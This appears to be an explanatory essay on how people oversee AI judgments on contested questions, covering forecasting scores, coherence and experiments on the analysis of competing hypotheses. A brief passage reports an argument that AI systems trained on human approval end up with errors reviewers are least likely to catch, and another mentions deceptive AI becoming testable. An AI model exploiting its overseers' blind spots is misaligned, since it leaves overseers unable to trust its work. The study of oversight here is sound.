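# Overseeing AI judgments on questions without settled answers

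## What makes a question unsettled, and how judgments are measured

People and institutions ask AI systems questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether a government will fall within the year, how a counsellor should answer a distressed patient, or whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. Such a question is a *contested question* if it has no accepted answer at the time of judging. *Oversight* is any procedure by which people, alone or helped by AI, check an AI's answer and decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. In most fields, overseers can test a procedure on problems with known solutions and count the wrong answers it fails to catch, but they cannot do this with contested questions because there are no accepted answers to compare against.

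People had to judge unsettled questions before AI existed. Intelligence agencies have long trained analysts in fixed procedures for laying out their reasoning, and scientists with opposing theories have sometimes designed a test together. AI researchers have added other methods, such as having two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the human part of oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when needed. Both tasks depend on the person being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

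*NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, gives an example of a claim on which experts may reasonably disagree. The claim is that, as of May 2026, most states openly say the United Nations Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and the evidence may or may not support "most states". The test's developers compared AI judges' verdicts with those of experts, using the experts' reconciled verdicts as the *answer key*, the accepted correct answers used to score judgments (also called ground truth). Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 cases in which the AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. One claim, for example, described "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme as expiring when some remained. Scoring against the answer key alone would have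 counted all of those cases as AI mistakes.

The Security Council claim contains several questions. Someone could count speeches, but they would also have to decide whether a call for more seats amounts to "openly" alleging a lack of legitimacy, and how bad a deficit must be to count as "serious". The information an overseer lacks depends on the kind of question. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that the design of oversight should start by establishing what reference information a judgment needs, before settling who checks it and how often.

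### Four kinds of unsettled question

Dated forecasts are the easiest to describe, because the answer will arrive. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, about the Millennium problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. They gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of these by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and someone did in November. Overseers of forecasts lack the time to wait for answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking about future events, collecting the predictions and scoring them as the events resolve, which can take months or years. For risks to humanity's survival, the answer may come too late to inform any decision, and *Improving Judgments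 of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Even one resolved forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 10% chance still happen about one time in ten. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, it takes roughly 90 resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% claims come true only 60% of the time.

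Other questions have no date by which they will be settled, but an experiment might settle them. For example, rival theorists have run joint experiments on which theory of consciousness better predicts recordings of brain activity. For these questions, the overseer lacks a decisive test, ideally one that both camps accept before they see the result. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits the good record of the natural sciences to experimental feedback and formal methods such as proof, and observes that neuroscience is harder because researchers have limited access to the brain.

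A whole profession can be wrong about a question that hasn't been tested. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of self-correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where researchers find hypotheses harder to verify. An overseer who uses expert opinion as the answer key for an untested question is assuming that the experts aren't making a similar mistake.

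Conceptual questions have no date or experiment that will settle them, so people have to reach a view by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. The definition depends on how answers can be checked, not on how abstract the thinking is. Relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith counts futurism as conceptual because the evaluator lacks the answer when it matters. When measuring judges, though, it is better to keep dated forecasts separate, because they can eventually be scored, unlike philosophical arguments.

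Conceptual questions lack feedback of any kind, which may do more harm when an AI writes the answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who mostly discuss research into AI safety, describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for a good answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train a system on human approval of such work, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues infer this from how training works and do not estimate how often it happens. Their argument implies that a reviewer's approval is weakest as evidence on the questions where the overseer has little other evidence.

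Value questions may have no single correct answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses after a 90-minute session meant to align their use of the scale. On the criterion of boundaries, one expert still gave a "2" to 92% of the responses, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The researchers attributed the gap to a stance on what an AI must disclaim, not to confusion about the instructions. More discussion might have brought the ratings closer together, but they could then have measured conformity within the group. This was one panel, and the researchers want to see others before anyone generalises, but it is a reason to be wary of the usual attempts to remove disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can erase important differences between raters. An overseer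 of value questions can check the facts an answer relies on, and perhaps whether the AI is even-handed between the sides, but has no correct answer to score the verdict against.

### Questions that change kind

A question can move from one category to another, sometimes overnight. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and through them the distribution of the prime numbers. It was open for 167 years but hardly contested, since mathematicians widely assumed it was true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. There was no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

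The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certifies the proof based on four checks. Experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code exactly matched the vetted statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Only the first check relied on human judgment about meaning. No one had to follow the argument, and perhaps no one yet could, so mathematicians knew the result was true well before they understood why. On November 22, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein posted the second version of a human-readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

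Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI that were once only theoretical became testable as AI systems improved. But most arguments in ethics or politics have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, and an overseer cannot count on one being developed.

### What there is to measure

A *judge* is the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. Judges can err in ways that call for different remedies. If an answer key exists, *accuracy*, in its simplest form, is the share of verdicts that match the key.

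*Calibration* is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. Of all the claims a judge holds at 70% confidence, about 70% should prove true. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report on American intelligence work, lists meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers among the well calibrated. All of them get a lot of good feedback on their judgments. Without orderly feedback, experts and laypeople alike are commonly overconfident. Contested questions provide little feedback, so overconfidence is a particular risk in judging them.

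However, good calibration alone takes little skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without checking any information about that day's weather. This forecaster lacks *resolution*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones by giving them different probabilities.

*Directional bias* is a tendency to err to one side. The National Research Council borrows a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick signals out of noise. The distinction is between what a person can discriminate and what that person's incentives lead them to report. An analyst afraid of raising a false alarm may see the danger as clearly as anyone and still understate it. The AI judge in *NewsBench* also leaned towards rejecting claims. The fact-checkers' second look showed that how much of that lean counted as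 error depended on the answer key.

*Scatter* is variation with no consistent direction, as when two equally good judges, or one judge on two different days, give different verdicts on the same answer. Averaging many judgments reduces scatter but not a bias that the judges share. Where the differences reflect values, as they seem to have among the mental-health experts, the average may represent a view that nobody on the panel holds.

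### The Brier score

The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what turned out true. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, write it as

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the landmarks: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25, because the gap is 0.5 whatever happens and 0.5² = 0.25.

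Judges A and B both accept the same ten claims. Seven turn out to be true, so both judges are right seven times. A was 70% confident in each claim, and B was 95% confident.

- A's score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.
- B's score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725.

The two are equally accurate, but B scores worse than someone who assigns 50% to every claim. Nearly all of B's penalty comes from the three false claims.

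A standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues also use, splits the score into three parts: BS = REL − RES + UNC. It groups the claims by stated probability. REL, for reliability, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that came true in each group, so a high figure means poor calibration. RES, for resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. UNC, for uncertainty, depends only on the mix of true and false claims; with seven true claims in ten, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table adds judge C, who is certain of five claims, all of them true, and gives 40% to the other five, two of which are true.

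| Judge | Probabilities given | Right verdicts | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| C | 100% for five, 40% for five | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Always 50% | 50% for all ten | none given | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |

A and C are both perfectly calibrated. Only C can tell the claims apart.

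Published scores can mislead readers who don't check what A's trick of quoting the overall rate would have scored. Li and colleagues tested models on prediction-market questions without letting them search for news. On questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models from that year scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant guess at the overall rate of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216, so the models beat that guess by much less than they beat 0.25.

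The score also gives judges a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose a judge believes a claim has probability q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Published Brier scores are not all on the same scale. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles the scores, so they run from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to something that happens gets 0.125 instead of the 0.0625 given by the single-outcome form, and constant answers of 50% score 0.5. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a Brier index, 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score.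 Higher is better on this index, and a Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50. Since March 2026, ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, has ranked them by a version of this index adjusted for question difficulty.

### Matching the world and agreeing with oneself

Unlike all of these scores, *coherence* can be measured without an answer key. A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, whether or not it matches the world. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an election. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the larger margin can't be more probable than the smaller one. Suppose a system gives 30% to a margin of at least 1% and, asked separately, 40% to a margin of at least 5%. A reader can know before anyone votes that at least one of those numbers is wrong.

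Coherent forecasts can still be wrong. If the system had said 90% and 80%, the pair would be coherent, but the candidate might still lose badly. Removing an incoherence also doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of repairing the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1. One method adjusted each set of clashing forecasts to obey the rules. It removed every measured violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Another had a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training. It also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. The most accurate method, a model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, improved the score by 9.3% but left some of the incoherence in place.

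Giving the same answer when a question is repeated is a still weaker form of self-agreement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports on an AI judge that assessed 2,160 attempts by AI agents at the tasks in a benchmark. Over two passes, the judge agreed with itself 98% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring 56% of the time. The judge's consistency doesn't help determine which of them was wrong when they disagreed.

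## Analysis of competing hypotheses: the method and its experimental record

Intelligence analysts judge contested questions, such as whether a foreign government is secretly building a weapon, and they may never learn the answer. Their agencies have tried to improve those judgments with *structured analytic techniques*, which are fixed sequences of steps meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. One of the best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), set out in a 1999 book. An analyst using ACH fills in a table rating how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Someone checking an AI's answer could do the same, or have the AI fill in the table. Experiments on ACH give some idea of how much this would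 help.

Heuer wanted to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. Such techniques were optional at first. That changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was based partly on intelligence about weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. An informant code-named Curveball had invented some of the most important claims. Many people blamed confirmation bias for the intelligence failure. In 2004, the US Congress passed a law requiring intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, which it called "alternative analysis". Britain and other countries made similar reforms.

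Hardly anyone had tested the techniques by then. Agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible and seemed better than doing nothing. A 2009 US government manual called ACH "highly effective" for problems with a lot of data, but cited no evidence.

### The eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, list the steps as trainers taught them to a group of British analysts:

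1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together.
2. List the relevant evidence, including the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work across each row, rating the item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable.
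4. Delete items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the lowest total is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or had another explanation.
7. Report the conclusion, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives.
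8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

Analysts call an item of evidence *diagnostic* if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. Working across the rows is supposed to make them check whether each item is diagnostic, instead of going down the column of their favourite hypothesis and collecting support for it.

The most disputed rule is in step 5. Suppose a ministry's computer network fails, and an analyst has to decide whether hackers or a faulty software update caused it. One common version of the rating scale runs from +2 for highly consistent to −2 for highly inconsistent.

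| Evidence | Hackers | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians found malicious software | +2 | 0 |
| A hacking group had threatened the ministry | +2 | 0 |
| The failure began at 2 a.m. | +2 | +1 |
| Someone copied files to a server abroad | +2 | 0 |
| The network recovered by itself within an hour | −2 | −1 |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−1** |
| Sum of all ratings | +8 − 2 = +6 | +1 − 1 = 0 |

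ACH ignores the positive ratings, so the faulty update wins. The four strong items pointing to hackers count for nothing.

The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. However, most intelligence questions are about particular events, and a single fact that doesn't seem to fit an explanation rarely rules it out. For example, the network's quick recovery might seem to count against hacking, but it might have recovered quickly because the hackers had finished.

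The usual standard for weighing uncertain evidence is Bayes' theorem. It starts from a *base rate*, how often each hypothesis is true in similar cases, and multiplies that by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Evidence can therefore make a hypothesis more probable as well as less. ACH has no step for base rates.

The ratings are also vague. Heuer's method doesn't define "consistent", so one analyst may rate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, while another rates how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Even analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and three count more strongly against B. Everyone gives A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. An analyst who readily uses −2 gives B a total of −6 and favours A. One who saves −2 for extreme cases gives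 B a total of −3 and favours B.

### A trial with fifty analysts

The most informative test so far took place during a training course at a British intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts, mostly new to the job and with an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups of 25. One group had half a day of ACH training before the task and was told to use the method. The other group could use any approach and was trained afterwards. In 2018 the researchers published the probabilities the analysts gave, and the following year Dhami and colleagues analysed the analysts' written working.

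The task was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew that the population was 5% Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda and 45% Dengo. They also had twelve facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait. A fictional truth serum guaranteed that the facts were right. The analysts estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

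The researchers used Bayes' theorem to calculate a benchmark. For each tribe, they multiplied its population share by the probability of a member having each of the man's twelve characteristics, then scaled the four results to sum to 100%. This gave Conda 46%, Dengo 31%, Bango 15% and Acanda 8%. Without the population shares (the base rates), the calculation gives Acanda 36% and Conda 33%, so an analyst who weighed the twelve characteristics perfectly but forgot the base rates would choose Acanda, the least likely tribe.

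| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the benchmark's ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its calculated usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

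Neither group did well. An average error of 0.26 means a typical probability was 26 percentage points away from the benchmark, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The ACH group had a larger average error, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The four probabilities summed to far more than 1 in both groups. The analysts seem to have judged each tribe separately and found some support for each. When the researchers asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities summed to nearly 1. The excess over 1 for the four tribes was larger in the ACH group, though again the difference wasn't significant. It accounts for most of the gap in accuracy, which nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 1.

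Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were useful for identifying the tribe, and the difference was statistically significant. But this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. In the ACH group, how well analysts rated the facts had almost no relationship with the error in their probabilities (a correlation of −0.10). In the other group, analysts who rated the facts well also tended to have smaller errors (−0.42). The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern and want to see it replicated. They suggest that people learn from ACH to compare hypotheses one fact at a time, but also learn a poor rule for combining the facts.

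The trial had only 25 people in each group, which gave it roughly a 30% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy as large as the one it observed. The 95% confidence interval ran from an error 0.02 smaller with ACH to one 0.11 larger. The result therefore makes a large benefit from ACH unlikely on this task, but it doesn't establish that ACH makes analysts less accurate.

The experiment also tested only one, artificial task. There was no real captive whose tribe could be checked, so "accuracy" meant agreement with a calculation that treats the twelve facts as independent of one another within each tribe. The very uneven population shares put ACH at a disadvantage because it doesn't use base rates. The analysts were also given the list of hypotheses, so ACH had no chance to help them think of new ones. The researchers argue that real cases are messier, with unreliable sources and missing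 evidence, and see no reason for ACH to do better there. That is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it because the information it supplied was complete and reliable.

### What the analysts did with the method

The comparison is harder to interpret because, judging by their written work, few of the trained analysts followed the method. According to Dhami and colleagues, only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which arguably improved their reasoning because it kept information that ACH would have discarded.

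The untrained analysts did some of what ACH recommends without being taught it. Fourteen of the 25 drew a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, and only four counted just the supporting evidence, the mistake ACH is meant to prevent. The trial therefore came closer to comparing two groups of table-makers, one with extra instructions, than to comparing structured with unstructured thinking.

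Those instructions did change some habits. Fifteen of the 25 trained analysts checked whether their conclusion depended on a few critical facts, compared with one of the untrained analysts. But the trained analysts were less consistent. Only one of them applied the rating scale in the same way to every fact, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Nine of the trained analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised table. The conclusions of all 16 untrained analysts for whom the comparison was possible matched their working.

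Most participants in the trial didn't use ACH properly, and a defender of the method could fairly object to the results on that ground. But the organisation's own trainers had taught them, so an agency that requires ACH is likely to see it used in a similar way. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier work in which army intelligence officers resisted the method even after training and repeated instructions. Agencies also change the method. In a 2013 handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. The Ministry calls this procedure ACH, although it counts the support that Heuer's rule ignores.

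### Whether it reduces confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH to reduce bias, so a fair test should measure bias as well as accuracy. An early experiment did this using the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*, the cause of which is still contested. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research company three explanations: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder too hard, static electricity had ignited it, or the gun captain had planted a device. A journal published another version of the study in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

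The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each one seemed. The ACH group also rated each item against each explanation as it arrived, while the others did this at the end.

Because there was no answer key, the researchers tested whether participants' existing beliefs predicted how they rated new evidence. The more confident participants were in an explanation after one round, the more they tended to rate the next round's evidence as supporting it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

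Participants rarely misread which way the evidence pointed. Only 14 of 984 ratings were opposite in direction to the researchers'. Instead, participants gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. A table may not show this, because each rating can look reasonable on its own.

ACH seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts. Their correlation was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without it. Among people who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that wasn't significant. These subgroups had only five to seven people each, and the statistical test counted every person nine times, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The groups also rated the evidence at different points, so timing might explain some of the difference.

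ACH did correct a different tendency, which was to see neutral evidence as supportive. When people who didn't use ACH misread evidence that the researchers considered neutral as support or opposition, 61 of their 78 misreadings were supportive. With ACH, the misreadings were almost evenly split, with 53 of 101 supportive. But the people who didn't use ACH weren't especially likely to make these mistakes in favour of their favourite explanation, so the tendency to see support was a general one. Cheikes and colleagues concluded that ACH in its existing form wasn't a robust remedy for confirmation bias, though they thought variations were worth testing. They also cite a 1999 experiment by Folker, in which ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not another.

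The version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff did no better in an experiment published in 2019. Participants assessed a scenario based on the pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many of them showed confirmation bias, or on how many gave evidence more weight because of its place in the sequence.

Other experiments found little bias for the method to remove. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) taught 191 law students either about ACH or about biases in general. The students read about a criminal suspect and chose six questions to ask from a list of 24, half of which could produce incriminating information and half exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave more weight to the exonerating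 evidence. Many students also failed to apply ACH properly. The result is weak evidence on whether ACH can reduce confirmation bias, since the students taught only about biases in general didn't show it either.

Research from 2024 raises similar doubts about professional analysts. Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked through short problems designed to show how they combined evidence. About 66% weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% counted only the supporting evidence and 15% counted only the contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Almost all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted just the contrary evidence did so, though that group had only nine people. Participants were told in advance whether each item supported or contradicted each hypothesis. The study could therefore show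 whether they ignored contrary evidence, but not whether they had the subtler bias in the USS *Iowa* experiment, where people decided for themselves how much each item counted.

The same research tested the layout of the table on 161 staff and students at a British university. Some saw hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, while others saw them in rows or read the same information as text. Those who saw hypotheses in rows were significantly less likely to choose the answer that comes from counting only supporting evidence. The column layout showed no such advantage. Rows may make it easier to consider everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next. However, the problems were small, with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence.

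### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

A common objection to the tribe experiment is that analysts don't receive exact percentages guaranteed by a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had a background check, which found one of the two possibilities "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. Each informant had a letter grade for reliability and each claim had a number grade, on the scales that NATO intelligence staff use.

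There were no right answers to score. Instead, the participants first said what probability they attached to each word and grade, and the researchers later checked their judgments against those numbers. For example, suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, trusts a top-graded informant 95% of the time and trusts a poorly graded one 55% of the time. The background check says the suspect is likely a street artist, the poorly graded informant agrees, and the top-graded informant says gang member. By that person's own numbers, the odds that the suspect is a gang member are

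(0.25 / 0.75) × (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 5.2 to 1,

or about 84%. If the person then answers 60%, their judgments are incoherent.

ACH didn't improve coherence on any of the measures. With or without it, participants' answers matched their own numbers on which hypothesis was more likely in about 65% of cases, and the answers were much too close to 50–50. Some cases were mirror images, with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped, so the probabilities should have swapped too. Participants' probabilities were off by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

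In their tables, ACH users also tended to rate an informant's claim as favouring the hypothesis the informant had named, even when the claim was as likely to be false as true and should have counted equally for both hypotheses. On average, these worthless claims affected the ratings about a third as much as completely certain ones did. People reviewing AI answers could easily make the same mistake by crediting a source because it agrees with the answer, without asking whether the source is reliable.

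Bayes' theorem is an obvious alternative to Heuer's scoring rule. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that broke the theorem into steps. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent. Correcting people's judgments statistically afterwards worked much better. Neither method handled overlapping evidence well. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The Bayesian method's failure suggests that a better scoring rule isn't enough if people have trouble supplying the numbers that go into it.

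### The case for keeping it

A critical review in 2024 covered seven articles on six experiments. The reviewers concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, although parts of the method might help. They advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. One of the two reviewers had helped run the tribe experiment and both experiments with Karvetski, so the review isn't an independent check on that work. But the teams behind the USS *Iowa* and law-student experiments had no such connection, and they didn't find a reliable benefit either.

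Stephen Coulthart was much more positive in a 2017 review of twelve structured techniques, writing that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". The experiments done before that review were small, and most didn't measure accuracy in numbers. One of the better ones, the USS *Iowa* study, found no benefit for experienced analysts. The larger experiments came after the review, and Coulthart's verdict is now hard to maintain, at least as a claim about accuracy.

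Many practitioners make a more modest case, that a technique can make an analyst's reasoning visible to managers and colleagues without replacing expertise or intuition. Heuer argued that a table could also show a team exactly where its members disagreed. Some evidence supports the claim about visibility. In a study of 20 students that Dhami and colleagues describe, those who used a version of ACH with added prompts about their arguments stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used the ordinary version. But a table helps a reviewer only if the analyst used it to reach the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion different from the one their table indicated. An overseer who asks an AI for such a table should check for the same mismatch, and would also need separate evidence that the AI had relied on the table. The participants in all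 of these experiments were people, so the results don't show how often a language model's table would match its conclusion.

Practitioners also value structured techniques for insight, such as an explanation that nobody had considered. Most of the experiments couldn't detect this because they gave participants the hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues describe one small exception, with 27 junior engineers. ACH users didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. But neither of those techniques was designed for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it.

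## Training, averaging and correcting for incoherence

ACH did little to improve accuracy, but other methods have measurably improved people's probabilities. The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, asked five university-based teams for daily probabilities on world events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the others that IARPA stopped funding them after two years. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the project's win to training, incentives for careful thinking in teams and prediction markets, elite groups of the best forecasters, and a finely tuned formula for combining forecasts.

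### An hour of training

The project recruited thousands of volunteers, most of them highly educated, and randomly assigned them to receive training or not. The first version of the training took about 45 minutes, and later versions took no more than an hour. Trainees learned to start with a comparison class by considering how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances. They also learned to average several estimates, use statistical models where these existed, watch for common biases, and avoid both excess caution and overconfidence.

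Trained forecasters did better in all four years. The scores below are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but they came from less than an hour of training and lasted for a forecasting season of about nine months. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already practiced for a year in the tournament, with regular feedback on their scores, did no better than untrained newcomers.

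In the first year, another randomly chosen group had training much like what intelligence agencies already gave their analysts. They learned to question assumptions, identify causes and think through best and worst cases. Their scores were 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, so structured thinking can help. They also learned to make the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 1, which isn't part of ACH.

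It is less clear which lessons mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate than others, while those that used political knowledge, such as who held power and what they wanted, were not. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and comparison classes may be easier to find for easier questions.

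Training also improved calibration. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed almost 500,000 forecasts from the competition's first three years. On average, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among those who had training and worked in teams.

### Teams and top forecasters

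The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the results of the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the second year, on forecasts made midway through the time a question was open, people working alone scored 0.39 without training and 0.36 with it. Teams scored 0.32 without training and 0.28 with it, so teamwork helped more than training did.

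Some of the benefit of teams came from seeing other people's numbers. In the first year, one group worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. They did better than people who couldn't see it and worse than teams. Team members could also share news articles and criticise each other's reasoning, and they had extra coaching in both, so the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from that of coaching. The teams also never had to meet in person, which may have made it easier to disagree.

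After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams. These were the original superforecasters. In the second year they scored 0.19 midway through a question, far ahead of the ordinary teams. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average.

That is good evidence that forecasting skill persists, but weaker evidence that grouping the best people together makes them better, because the project had no comparison group of top forecasters who kept working alone or in ordinary teams. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and forecasters who keep updating benefit from the latest news.

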